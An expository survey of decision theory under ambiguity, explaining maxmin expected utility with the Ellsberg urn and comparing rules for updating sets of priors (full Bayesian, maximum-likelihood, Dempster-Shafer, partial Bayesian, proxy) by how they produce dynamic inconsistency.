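# Dynamic inconsistency and information aversion in ambiguity-averse learning agents

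## Sets of priors, worst-case choice and two demands on sequential decisions

In decision theory, an agent is dynamically inconsistent if it later wants to depart from a plan it judged best, even though the plan provided for everything that has happened. It is averse to information if it would rather decide without seeing a free signal. Both traits can appear in learning agents that are averse to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty for which they have no single probability distribution. Such an agent holds a set of distributions and ranks its options by their worst expected result over the set. It can also become less certain as it learns, whatever it observes.

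Economists and statisticians have done most of the work on these problems. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a handbook survey by Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), traces the main motivation for this work to two thought experiments that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. This section needs only one of them.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg was arguing against a theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage showed that if an agent's choices obey a short list of axioms, the agent behaves as though it assigned a single probability to each event and chose the option with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An observer can infer the probabilities from the agent's bets, since an agent that would rather bet on rain than on sunshine for the same prize presumably thinks rain is more likely.

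Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. This section uses the colours from Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, in which the urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow, again in an unknown proportion. A bet on one ball drawn at random is a list of three payoffs, for black, red and yellow in that order.

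People typically choose (1,0,0), a bet on black, over (0,1,0), a bet on red. They also typically choose (0,1,1), a bet on red or yellow, over (1,0,1), a bet on black or yellow. In both cases they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is one third for black and two thirds for red or yellow.

No single probability distribution fits both choices. Preferring (1,0,0) to (0,1,0) requires P(black) > P(red). Preferring (0,1,1) to (1,0,1) requires P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(red) > P(black). A larger prize or a different attitude to risk would not remove the contradiction, because the bets all have the same two possible outcomes and differ only in their probabilities.

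These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, an axiom requiring that if two options pay the same in some event, changing that common payoff should not change which option the agent prefers. Here the common payoff is the one on yellow, which goes from 0 to 1. The principle is intuitively appealing because the choice between black and red makes no difference if the ball is yellow, so it seems that what yellow pays should not matter. Yet when Ellsberg had people reconsider their answers in light of the axioms, some of them, including Savage, kept the choices that violated the principle.

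Not everybody chooses this way. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) examined how 154 people divided money among three assets, one of which paid off with a known probability of 1/3. A model that weighs the best and worst cases for the ambiguous payoffs better explained the choices of about 43 percent of the subjects, and a model with a single uniform distribution better explained the choices of about 45 percent.

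Probabilities evidently matter to people who make Ellsberg's choices. All four bets have a minimum payoff of 0 and a maximum of 1, so a rule that considered only the worst payoff, or some average of the worst and the best, would leave them indifferent. Ellsberg explained the choices by the quality of people's information, meaning how much there is, how reliable it is and whether it conflicts, and he used "ambiguity" for what poor information produces. A person facing the urn can rule out most distributions over the colours, because black must have probability 1/3, but a range of distributions remains, with little reason to favour one over another.

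### Maxmin expected utility

A state is a complete description of how the uncertainty turns out (here, the colour of the ball), and an event is a set of states. An act, such as any of the four bets, assigns an outcome to every state.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1989, proposed that an agent with too little information to settle on one distribution considers a set of them. This is the set of priors, or credal set, written C. The agent values an act f at its lowest expected utility over the set,

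$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}\ \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where s runs over the states and u is the utility of an outcome. It then picks the act with the highest value, hence "maxmin". If C holds a single distribution, the formula is ordinary expected utility.

The set is closed, so the minimum exists, and convex, so it contains every weighted average of its members. Requiring convexity does not change the minimum, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities and an average of two distributions therefore never gives a lower expected utility than the worse of the two.

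Gilboa and Schmeidler also worked out which preferences have this form. The version of Savage's approach they start from includes an independence axiom: if the agent prefers f to g, mixing each with any third act in the same proportion does not change that preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same outcome in every state. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which makes a mixture of two equally good acts at least as good as either. Together with standard conditions (a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and a preference for acts that are better in every state), these axioms hold exactly when some utility function and some set C represent the agent's choices by the formula above. C is unique unless the agent is indifferent among all acts.

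Independence is weakened to allow for hedging. In the urn, red and yellow are equally ambiguous, and a bet on either alone may have a poor chance of winning. If a fair coin decides which of the two colours the bet is on, the chance of winning is exactly 1/3 whatever the split. An agent that dislikes ambiguity therefore has reason to prefer this mixture to either bet, even though it is indifferent between the two bets. Mixing with a constant payoff offers no such protection, so the axiom is kept for those mixtures.

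For the urn, Hanany and Klibanoff take utility equal to payoff and use the set

$$C=\left\{\left(\tfrac13,\ \alpha,\ \tfrac23-\alpha\right)\ :\ \tfrac14\le\alpha\le\tfrac5{12}\right\}.$$

Black has probability 1/3, red has probability α, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − α, which also ranges from 1/4 to 5/12. The agent therefore treats red and yellow alike. The agent evaluates the four bets as follows.

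| Bet | Payoffs (black, red, yellow) | Expected utility | Worst α | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (1,0,0) | 1/3 | any | 1/3 |
| Red | (0,1,0) | α | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Red or yellow | (0,1,1) | α + (2/3 − α) = 2/3 | any | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | (1,0,1) | 1/3 + (2/3 − α) = 1 − α | 5/12 | 7/12 |

Black beats red by 1/3 to 1/4, and red or yellow beats black or yellow by 2/3 to 7/12. These are Ellsberg's choices.

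The interval from 1/4 to 5/12 is somewhat arbitrary. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that any set works if the known colour has probability 1/3 and the probability of the rival colour ranges from below 1/3 to above it. With the widest possible set, where α can be anything from 0 to 2/3, a bet on red is worth nothing, as if the urn held no red balls. Ellsberg's own rule was milder. It takes a weighted average of the expected utility under a best-guess distribution and the worst case over the distributions the agent still finds reasonable, which is equivalent to maxmin over a set shrunk towards the best guess. If the best guess is equal probabilities with a weight of 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 can go to any possible split, α ranges from exactly 1/4 to 5/12. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent can therefore be seen as fairly confident that the colours are evenly divided, but still somewhat cautious.

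### Plans, and two demands on them

So far the agent makes one choice, and the ball's color determines the payoff. Now suppose that after the draw, but before choosing between black and red, the agent learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 0 in one version of the problem and 1 in the other, regardless of any choice. If it is not, the agent bets on black or red and receives 1 for a correct bet.

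A plan is a choice, made in advance, of what to do after each possible observation. Here there is only one real decision, so the plans are "if not yellow, bet on black" and "if not yellow, bet on red". Each plan fixes what the agent will receive for each colour, and so it produces an act. When yellow pays 0, the plan to bet on black produces (1,0,0) and the plan to bet on red produces (0,1,0). When yellow pays 1, they produce (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). If, as is usually assumed, an agent values a plan as it values the act the plan produces, the table above shows that the best plan is to bet on black when yellow pays 0 and on red when yellow pays 1.

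Dynamic consistency requires that a plan judged best in advance still be judged best after each observation it provided for. In Hanany and Klibanoff's version, if the agent picks g from the available plans and then observes the event E, no available plan that pays the same as g in every state outside E may now look strictly better than g. The comparison is restricted to plans that match g outside E because someone who spreads a fixed budget over several bets and then learns which event occurred will wish that all the money had gone on that event. Such regret about money already spent on other contingencies does not make the agent inconsistent.

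*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) sets a stronger demand, which applies to every pair of acts, including acts the agent would never choose. If two acts coincide up to now and one of them will be at least as good as the other whatever the agent observes next, that act must be at least as good already. The weaker version is enough for the urn. An agent that satisfies it doesn't need to commit to its plan in advance, because it will still want to follow the plan later.

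Consequentialism constrains only the choice made after an observation, which may depend on what can still happen but not on outcomes the observation has excluded or on past choices. Epstein and Schneider include the main part of this requirement in their axiom for conditional preference, which makes the agent indifferent between two acts with the same payoffs in every state that is still possible. In the urn example, once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, it chooses between a payoff of 1 on black and a payoff of 1 on red. It can no longer receive the payoff on yellow, whether that was 0 or 1, so a consequentialist agent makes the same choice in both versions. Consequentialism is appealing partly for practical reasons, because the agent can treat the rest of its problem as if it were the whole problem and solve a long sequence of decisions by starting from the last.

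### Why expected utility meets both demands

An agent with one probability distribution P that updates by Bayes' rule satisfies both demands, and the proof takes a few lines. For any event E with positive probability, and with Eᶜ for its complement, the expected utility of a plan f splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(f)]=P(E)\,\mathbb{E}[u(f)\mid E]+P(E^c)\,\mathbb{E}[u(f)\mid E^c].$$

If two plans pay the same outside E, their second terms are equal, so the difference between their expected utilities is P(E) times the difference between their expected utilities given E. Since P(E) is positive, the plan that is better in advance is also better after the agent observes E, which is dynamic consistency. Consequentialism also holds, because the agent ranks plans after the observation by 𝔼[u(f) | E], which does not depend on payoffs outside E.

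Suppose an agent is sure that α = 1/4, so that black, red and yellow have probabilities 1/3, 1/4 and 5/12. The expected payoff from planning to bet on black is then 1/12 more than from planning to bet on red, whether yellow pays 0 (1/3 against 1/4) or 1 (3/4 against 2/3). Given that the ball is not yellow, which has probability 7/12, black has probability 4/7 and red 3/7. The difference is now 1/7, which is 1/12 divided by 7/12.

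Epstein and Schneider describe the converse as well known. If an agent's preferences have the expected-utility form after every observation, they are dynamically consistent only if the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Hanany and Klibanoff prove a version of this and regard dynamic consistency as the primary justification for Bayesian updating. An expected-utility agent can therefore meet both demands, but only by updating with Bayes' rule.

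### Why the worst case does not separate

The proof depended on a cancellation, and with a set of priors the cancellation fails. The maxmin value of a plan is

$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}\Big[p(E)\,\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)\mid E]+p(E^c)\,\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)\mid E^c]\Big].$$

The same p appears in both terms, so the p that minimizes the sum depends on the payoffs in both. If a payoff outside E changes, a different p may minimize the sum, with different probabilities for the states inside E.

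In the urn one can watch this happen. An act that pays b on black, r on red and y on yellow has expected utility

$$\tfrac13 b+\alpha r+\left(\tfrac23-\alpha\right)y=\tfrac13 b+\tfrac23 y+\alpha\,(r-y).$$

The worst case is the smallest α, 1/4, if red pays more than yellow, and the largest, 5/12, if red pays less. If an act pays nothing on any colour, adding a payoff of 1 on red raises its value by 1/4 and adding it on black raises it by 1/3, so the payoff is worth more on black. If the act already pays 1 on yellow only, its worst case is an urn with few yellow balls and many red ones. Adding a payoff of 1 on red then raises the value by 5/12, because red pays when yellow is least likely, while adding it on black still raises it by 1/3. Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009), in *Decision theory under uncertainty*, describe the two obscure colours, red and yellow, as complements, because the agent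 has information about their union that it cannot break down.

This dependence undermines even the notion of what an agent prefers "given" an event. Under Savage's definition, the agent prefers f to g given E if it prefers, in advance, an act that pays like f on E to one that pays like g on E, where both pay the same outside E. Machina and Siniscalchi stress that this definition works only because the sure-thing principle makes that common payoff irrelevant. For the agent with the urn, the common payoff matters: if both bets pay 0 on yellow, Savage's definition makes black the better bet given that the ball is not yellow, but if both pay 1 on yellow, it makes red the better bet.

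## Three rules for updating a set of priors

Savage's definition leaves the agent without a settled preference once it knows that the ball is not yellow, so the theory needs a rule that turns the old set of priors into a new one. The agent can then apply maxmin expected utility to the new set. Under most such rules, the agent first decides which priors to keep in light of what it observed, then applies Bayes' rule to each. The rules differ mainly in which priors they keep.

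In the urn example the observed event E is "not yellow". A prior that gives red the probability α gives E the probability 1/3 + α, which runs from 7/12 (at α = 1/4) to 3/4 (at α = 5/12). Applying Bayes' rule to that prior yields

$$p(\text{black}\mid E)=\frac{1/3}{1/3+\alpha}=\frac{1}{1+3\alpha}.$$

So the priors differ both in how likely they make the observation and in the probabilities they give after it. The more red balls the urn holds, the more likely a non-yellow draw is, and the less likely a non-yellow ball is to be black.

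### Full Bayesian updating

Under full Bayesian updating the agent keeps everything:

$$C_E=\{\,p(\cdot\mid E)\ :\ p\in C\,\}.$$

For the urn, Hanany and Klibanoff calculate that black's probability then ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. The agent values each bet at its worst case, which is 4/9 for black and 1 − 4/7 = 3/7 for red. It therefore bets on black, although the difference is only 1/63.

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, gave the axioms for this rule. The agent uses maxmin expected utility both before and after the observation, its tastes for outcomes stay the same, and payoffs outside E do not affect its choices after E. One further axiom links its preferences before and after the observation. If the agent is indifferent between an act f and a sure payoff c given E, then in advance it must be indifferent between c and an act that pays like f on E and pays c otherwise.

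For example, the bet on black is worth 4/9 given "not yellow", so the act (1, 0, 4/9) should be worth 4/9 before the draw. The worst prior for that act is α = 5/12, which gives yellow a probability of 1/4, so the act is worth 1/3 + (1/4)(4/9) = 4/9, as required.

The same calculation works for any set. Under a prior p, the combined act has expected utility

$$p(E)\,\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)\mid E]+(1-p(E))\,c,$$

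writing c for the utility of the sure payoff as well. If c is the lowest conditional expectation in the set, this average can't fall below c under any prior, and it equals c under the prior that produced the minimum. It makes no difference how large p(E) is. That is why the axiom leads to a rule that ignores how well each prior predicted the observation. Pires also proved the converse: if the agent dropped one of the Bayesian posteriors from a convex set, or added a new one, some act would violate the axiom. The proof needs every prior to give E a positive probability. Otherwise the axiom guarantees only that the new set contains all the posteriors that Bayes' rule can produce.

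Pires credits one direction of the result to Jean-Yves Jaffray, who had shown that c is the only number for which the combined act is worth exactly c in advance. One can therefore compute a worst-case conditional expectation by trying values of c in an unconditional problem. Peter Walley's "generalised Bayes rule" uses the same idea.

Pires concedes that it may look extreme to keep priors that gave the observation a very small probability, but thinks this suits an agent cautious enough to use maxmin. Such an agent would reject a distribution only if it was sure the distribution was wrong. Lin (2024), in *Updating under Imprecise Information*, starts from a similar comparison with sure payoffs in a setting where the agent does not know exactly how its signal arises. If the agent would prefer an uncertain act to a sure payoff under every account of the signal it can identify, it should choose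 the uncertain act. The resulting rule is again maxmin, over a set within the convex hull of the possible posteriors.

### Maximum-likelihood updating

Under maximum-likelihood updating the agent keeps only the priors that gave the observation the highest probability:

$$C_E^{ML}=\Big\{\,p(\cdot\mid E)\ :\ p\in C,\ p(E)=\max_{q\in C}q(E)\Big\}.$$

In the urn example, this leaves one prior, α = 5/12. Black then has probability 4/9 and red has 5/9, so the agent bets on red.

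An agent can also reach the same preference by reasoning about evidence. Learning that the ball is not yellow gives the agent some reason to think the urn holds fewer yellow balls than red ones. Since the number of black balls is known, red looks better than it did before. Suleymanov (2025) makes this argument in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* about an agent that was initially indifferent between the colours.

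The axiomatic argument comes from *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1993), which tries to derive an agent's conditional preferences from its existing ones. Savage's comparison depends on the common payoff outside E, so Gilboa and Schmeidler fix that payoff. As Pires explains, they favour setting it to the best available prize. The agent then behaves as if it would have received the best possible outcome had E not occurred. The rule therefore expresses disappointment that E occurred, which they consider appropriate for a pessimist. Other choices of the payoff outside E give other rules in the same family.

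When the best prize in the urn is 1, the agent compares (1,0,1) with (0,1,1). It already preferred (0,1,1) before the draw, so it chooses red.

To see where likelihood comes in, give the best prize a utility of 1. An act that pays like f on E and pays the best prize otherwise has expected utility

$$1-p(E)\,\big(1-\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)\mid E]\big).$$

The agent can lose utility only if E occurs. A pessimistic evaluation therefore favours a prior that makes E likely and makes f do badly on E. For an important class of sets, defined in the next subsection, a single prior can do both as fully as possible. The worst-case prior is then always one of those that make E most likely, and the ranking of acts matches maxmin over the maximum-likelihood posteriors. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, points out that this axiomatisation does not extend to sets of priors in general.

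Maximum-likelihood updating violates Pires's axiom. Given "not yellow", the bet on red is worth 5/9. The axiom then requires that the act (0, 1, 5/9), which pays 5/9 if the ball is yellow and the same as the bet otherwise, also be worth 5/9 before the draw. It is worth only 13/27, because the worst case before the draw is an urn with few red balls, which the agent rules out after observing "not yellow".

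An agent can use evidence to choose among priors without being averse to ambiguity. Suleymanov's agent maximises expected utility using a single best guess, but also has a set of priors it cannot rule out. After an observation, it selects the maximum-likelihood prior whose posterior is closest to the ordinary Bayesian update of its best guess, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), and adopts that posterior. For example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, with at least 20 blue and at least 10 green, and the agent's best guess is 40 blue and 20 green. If it learns that a drawn ball is not green, ordinary Bayesian updating would give blue a probability of 4/7. Suleymanov's agent instead updates from the composition that makes this observation most likely, 50 blue and 10 green, and arrives at 5/8. Suleymanov characterises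 the rule by axioms on the agent's prior and posteriors, and shows that an observer can work out the whole set of plausible priors from these beliefs.

### Dempster-Shafer updating

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer worked with lower probabilities instead of sets of priors. The lower probability of an event, v(A), is the smallest probability that any prior in the set gives it. In the urn, v is 1/3 for black, 1/4 for red, 1/4 for yellow, 7/12 for "black or yellow" and 2/3 for "red or yellow". Their rule for conditioning on E is

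$$v(A\mid E)=\frac{v(A\cup E^c)-v(E^c)}{1-v(E^c)}.$$

The denominator is the upper probability of E, which is the highest probability that any prior gives to E. A little algebra shows that the upper probability of A given E is the upper probability of "A and E" divided by the upper probability of E, which is Bayes' rule applied to upper probabilities.

For the urn, Eᶜ is "yellow", and

$$v(\text{black}\mid E)=\frac{7/12-1/4}{3/4}=\frac49,\qquad v(\text{red}\mid E)=\frac{2/3-1/4}{3/4}=\frac59.$$

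These lower probabilities add up to 1, so no ambiguity remains. The agent has the same posterior as under maximum-likelihood updating, and it bets on red.

The two rules agree here because of the shape of the set of priors. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2012), in *When Is Ambiguity Attitude Constant?*, give the definitions needed to describe that shape. A capacity assigns a number to each event, with 0 for the impossible event, 1 for the certain one, and never a smaller number for a larger event. It is convex if

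$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\ \ge\ v(A)+v(B)$$

for all events A and B. Its core is the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least the probability v assigns to it. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that Dempster-Shafer and maximum-likelihood updating coincide whenever the set of priors is the core of a convex capacity. Convexity ensures that some prior in the core gives both Eᶜ and "A or Eᶜ" their lowest probabilities at once. The numerator of Dempster and Shafer's formula is then the least weight that A can have among the priors that make E most likely.

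The urn's set meets this condition. Any distribution in the core must give black at least 1/3 and "red or yellow" at least 2/3, so black gets exactly 1/3. Red and yellow must each get at least 1/4, so the core contains exactly the priors with α between 1/4 and 5/12.

Maximum-likelihood updating and Dempster and Shafer's formula can give different results when the set of priors is not a core. Kovach considers an urn with red, blue and yellow balls and a set consisting of the distributions (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and all their mixtures. Only the first distribution gives "not yellow" the maximum probability of 0.9, so maximum-likelihood updating makes red and blue equally likely. Dempster and Shafer's formula instead gives red a range from 1/2 to 2/3. The formula uses only the set's lower probabilities, which also allow some distributions outside the set. One of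 these is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which gives red a posterior probability of 2/3.

Full Bayesian updating has a counterpart for lower probabilities too, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed. Asano and Kojima (2018), in *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, write it as

$$v(A\mid E)=\frac{v(A\cap E)}{v(A\cap E)+1-v(A\cup E^c)}.$$

On the urn, this rule gives 4/9 for black and 3/7 for red, the same worst cases as before. But *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs* (2021) notes that it is not always equivalent to full Bayesian updating. According to Pires, Jaffray showed that lower probabilities do not always determine the set of posteriors. Asano and Kojima derive the Dempster-Shafer rule from consequentialism and a weakened form of dynamic consistency, for agents whose beliefs are capacities.

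Dempster-Shafer theory also gives a more concrete picture of updating in the urn example. Some convex capacities are belief functions, which come from dividing a total weight of 1 among events, with no negative weights. The lower probability of an event is then the sum of the weights on the events it contains. In the urn, black carries 1/3, red 1/4, yellow 1/4, and "red or yellow" the remaining 1/6, which the agent cannot divide between the two colours. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the weight on yellow disappears and Dempster-Shafer updating moves the whole undivided 1/6 to red. Black then has 4/12 and red has 5/12, again a ratio of 4 to 5. Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Dempster-Shafer Updating and Additivity of the Core*, use a decomposition of this kind to give a simple proof that the rule coincides with maximum-likelihood updating for belief functions.

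### Too little inference and too much

Kovach illustrates the problem with both approaches through an investor who consults three experts. They give the economy's chances of growing, staying constant and shrinking as (7/12, 1/3, 1/12), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/12, 1/3, 7/12). News of rising unemployment then rules out growth. The experts had put the probability of no growth at 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. A full Bayesian investor still trusts all three equally, including the first, who thought growth more likely than not. A maximum-likelihood investor uses only the forecast of the third and most pessimistic expert, which now puts the probability of shrinkage at 7/11. Yet the second expert did nearly as well, and that expert's forecast now puts the probability of shrinkage at only 1/5.

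In the urn the evidence is weaker still. The worst prior gave "not yellow" a probability of 7/12 and the best gave it 3/4, so full Bayesian updating loses little by treating the priors alike after one draw. The maximum-likelihood agent, however, started with a wide range of possible compositions and now acts as though it were sure that exactly 50 of the 120 balls are red. Learning that one ball was not yellow justifies much less confidence than that.

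Discarding priors also makes the order of the evidence matter. Kovach gives an example with four states and priors of the form (1/4, 1/4 − β, 1/4 + 2β, 1/4 − β), where β lies between 0 and 1/8. If a maximum-likelihood agent learns at once that the state is one of the first two, it concludes that β = 0 and considers them equally likely. If it first learns only that the fourth state is ruled out, it concludes that β = 1/8. When it later learns that the third is also ruled out, it has the same information as in the first case, but it has already discarded the other priors and gives the first state a probability of 2/3. Full Bayesian updating avoids this because it never discards priors.

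Neither full Bayesian updating nor maximum-likelihood updating allows an agent to learn from complete ignorance, where the set of priors contains every distribution over the states. After any observed event, full Bayesian updating returns every distribution over the remaining states. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the priors that gave the event probability 1, which are the same distributions.

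*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim 2026) shows that full Bayesian updating can give inconsistent valuations even when all the priors predict the evidence equally well, so that there is no reason to discard any of them and the two rules coincide. In a simplified version of Lim's example, a policy is equally likely to do harm or good. Its effect is between −3 and −1 if harmful and between 1 and 3 if beneficial. The agent is sure that the effect averages zero, so the expected harm and expected benefit must be the same size, and approving the policy is worth 0 under every prior. If a signal then reveals whether the policy is harmful, the worst case is −3 after bad news and 1 after good news, for an average of −1. That average combines a large harm with a small benefit, which the agent's original set of priors ruled out.

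Lim proves that, when all the priors assign the same probabilities to the data, the posterior sets average back to the original set only if the agent's uncertainty is separate for each group of possibilities that the data cannot distinguish. No restriction can link one group to another, as the requirement that the effect average zero does. Lim argues that updating every prior is appropriate only when the groups are separate in this way.

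### Keeping the priors that predicted well enough

Kovach's partial Bayesian updating replaces the choice between all the priors and the best ones with a threshold ρ between 0 and 1:

$$C_E^{\rho}=\Big\{\,p(\cdot\mid E)\ :\ p\in C,\ p(E)\ge\rho\,\max_{q\in C}q(E)\Big\}.$$

A threshold of 0 gives full Bayesian updating and a threshold of 1 gives maximum-likelihood updating. The threshold may differ from event to event, so an agent can draw weaker conclusions from a source it considers unreliable.

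With ρ = 8/9 in the urn, a prior survives if it gave "not yellow" a probability of at least 2/3, which requires α to be at least 1/3. Black's probability then ranges from 4/9 to 1/2. The bet on black is worth 4/9 and the bet on red 1/2, so the agent chooses red. The agent needs very little inference to reach this choice. Every prior survives at thresholds up to 7/9, the two bets are equally good at 4/5, and the agent prefers red at any higher threshold.

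Kovach's characterisation rests mainly on two axioms. The first keeps half of Pires's condition. If the agent would accept f on E and a sure payoff x elsewhere in place of x everywhere, then after observing E it must still find f at least as good as x. The second axiom implies that an agent that keeps a prior also keeps every prior that gave E a higher probability. Kovach also shows that a higher threshold makes the agent less ambiguity-averse after the observation.

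An intermediate threshold does not always produce intermediate behaviour. In Kovach's urn with three colours, both full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating leave the agent indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue after learning "not yellow". With a threshold of 1/2, red's probability ranges from 3/10 to 3/4. A bet on red is then worth 3/10 and a bet on blue 1/4, so the agent strictly prefers red.

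Other rules lie between the extremes. Relative maximum-likelihood updating, which Kovach attributes to Cheng, shrinks the whole set towards the maximum-likelihood priors before applying Bayes' rule. On the two-colour split in the running urn example, shrinking the set halfway gives the same result as a threshold of 8/9. In larger sets, the rule can discard a prior while keeping another that predicted the observation less well, which Kovach's axiom forbids. In Hill's *Updating confidence in beliefs* (2022), the agent keeps only the conditional beliefs it is more confident in. Full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating are special cases of Hill's framework, which also avoids their trouble with complete ignorance.

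### Updating by proxy

In *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) propose a different rule for agents whose lower probabilities form a belief function. Before updating, the agent replaces its beliefs with a "proxy" in which each possible observation has a definite probability. If a weighted event overlaps several observations, the agent splits its weight among them in proportion to the number of states each one shares with the event. In the urn, the event "red or yellow" has weight 1/6 and overlaps both "not yellow" and "yellow", so half the weight goes to each. Red then has probability 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, the same as black. After "not yellow", each has probability 1/2, so the agent is indifferent between the two bets.

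The rules are easy to compare because each can be described by how much of the undivided weight of 1/6 it assigns to red.

| Rule | Share of the 1/6 that goes to red | Probability of black | Value of betting on black | Value of betting on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | anything from none to all | 4/9 to 4/7 | 4/9 | 3/7 |
| Maximum-likelihood and Dempster-Shafer | all | 4/9 | 4/9 | 5/9 |
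| Partial Bayesian, ρ = 8/9 | half to all | 4/9 to 1/2 | 4/9 | 1/2 |
| Proxy | half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Gul and Pesendorfer derive their rule from four conditions. Full Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer updating satisfy the two basic conditions on how to condition and mix beliefs, and a symmetry condition that makes the labels of the states irrelevant. Both rules violate the fourth, which Gul and Pesendorfer paraphrase as "not all news can be bad news." It requires that if a bet would be worth at most c after every possible observation, it is worth at most c now.

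Their example has a fair draw select one of two urns, K or U. Urn K holds two red and two green balls. Urn U also holds four balls, with at least one of each colour. The agent sees a ball from the selected urn and bets that the urn was K. Before the agent sees the ball, the bet is worth 1/2. Under both full Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer updating, its value falls to 2/5 whichever colour appears, because the agent supposes that U holds three balls of the colour it has seen. The proxy for U holds two balls of each colour, so under Gul and Pesendorfer's rule the value stays at 1/2.

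In exchange, the agent must accept that the value it places on a bet can depend on the order in which it learns things. Suppose the agent wins if a ball drawn from an unknown mixture of blue and green is blue and a fair coin lands heads, or if the ball is green and the coin lands tails. If the agent sees the ball first, it has an even chance of winning whatever the colour. If it sees the coin first, it is betting on a colour whose probability it does not know, and an ambiguity-averse agent values that bet less.

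## How updating reverses an earlier plan

Each of these rules gives the agent the same set of posteriors after "not yellow", whatever yellow would have paid. But the agent's best plan is to bet on black when yellow pays 0 and on red when yellow pays 1. Any rule that leaves the agent strictly preferring one of these two colours will therefore reverse one of the plans.

### The two reversals

Suppose yellow pays 1 and the agent uses full Bayesian updating. It plans to bet on red, which is worth 2/3 under every prior. After it learns that the ball is not yellow, a bet on black is worth 4/9 and a bet on red 3/7, so it bets on black. Its overall behaviour amounts to the act (1,0,1), which was worth only 7/12 before the draw. The agent abandons its original plan even though it had already taken this news into account when planning.

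When yellow pays 0, the same agent bets on black as planned, but an agent that uses maximum-likelihood updating reverses its plan. It plans to bet on black, which is worth 1/3. After learning "not yellow", it gives red a probability of 5/9 and bets on red, which amounts to choosing (0,1,0), worth 1/4 in advance.

Both reversals lower the agent's worst-case probability of winning, taken over its original set of priors, by 1/12. The true odds may be better than this worst case. If the urn holds only 30 red balls, for example, the full Bayesian agent that switches to black when yellow pays 1 wins with probability 3/4 instead of 2/3. But the agent had already considered that urn when it made its plan, and it chose red because other urns were less favourable to black.

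### How the worst case moves

The first reversal becomes easier to understand if one splits the plan to bet on red into its two branches. With yellow paying 1, the expected payoff at the two ends of the set of priors is

$$\alpha=\tfrac14:\quad \tfrac7{12}\cdot\tfrac37+\tfrac5{12}\cdot 1=\tfrac23,\qquad\qquad \alpha=\tfrac5{12}:\quad \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac59+\tfrac14\cdot 1=\tfrac23.$$

In each sum, the first term is the probability of "not yellow" times the probability of red given "not yellow", and the second is the payoff from yellow. If the urn has few red balls, the bet on red does badly after "not yellow", but the urn then has more yellow balls, which make up the difference exactly. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, yellow can no longer compensate for a shortage of red. The full Bayesian agent then judges the bet on red by the urn with the fewest red balls, even though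 the whole plan had the same expected payoff for that urn as for any other.

Maximum-likelihood updating moves the worst case in the other direction. When yellow pays 0, the agent plans against red because of the urn with the fewest red balls. That urn also gives "not yellow" its lowest probability, so the agent discards it after observing "not yellow". The agent therefore judges red by its least favourable prior before the observation and by its most favourable prior afterwards.

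Neither shift can happen to an agent with a single prior, because it judges the whole plan and what remains of it by that same prior.

### What the agent cannot keep

The problem does not depend on maxmin or any particular updating rule. *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* (Galanis, 2019) derives the conflict on the same urn from Ellsberg's choices alone. To be dynamically consistent after learning "not yellow", an agent that prefers (1,0,0) to (0,1,0) must still favour black when yellow pays 0, and an agent that prefers (0,1,1) to (1,0,1) must favour red when yellow pays 1. Consequentialism, however, requires the same choice in both cases.

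The argument works for any event E. If two acts pay the same outside E, dynamic consistency, applied to all acts, requires the agent to rank them in advance as it would after learning E. Consequentialism makes the ranking after E independent of payoffs outside E. Changing the common payoff therefore cannot change the ranking in advance, which is Savage's sure-thing principle. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, calls this result a folk theorem and traces it to Savage's book. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, formally proved the link between dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating. Because an agent that is sensitive to ambiguity violates the sure-thing principle, it cannot satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism on all events.

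A further assumption, usually called reduction, is that the agent values a plan only by the act it produces. Some theories drop this assumption, for example by letting the agent care about when its uncertainty is resolved. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that dropping it does not restore Ellsberg's choices in the dynamic urn, because an agent that is consequentialist when it bets must still bet the same way in both versions.

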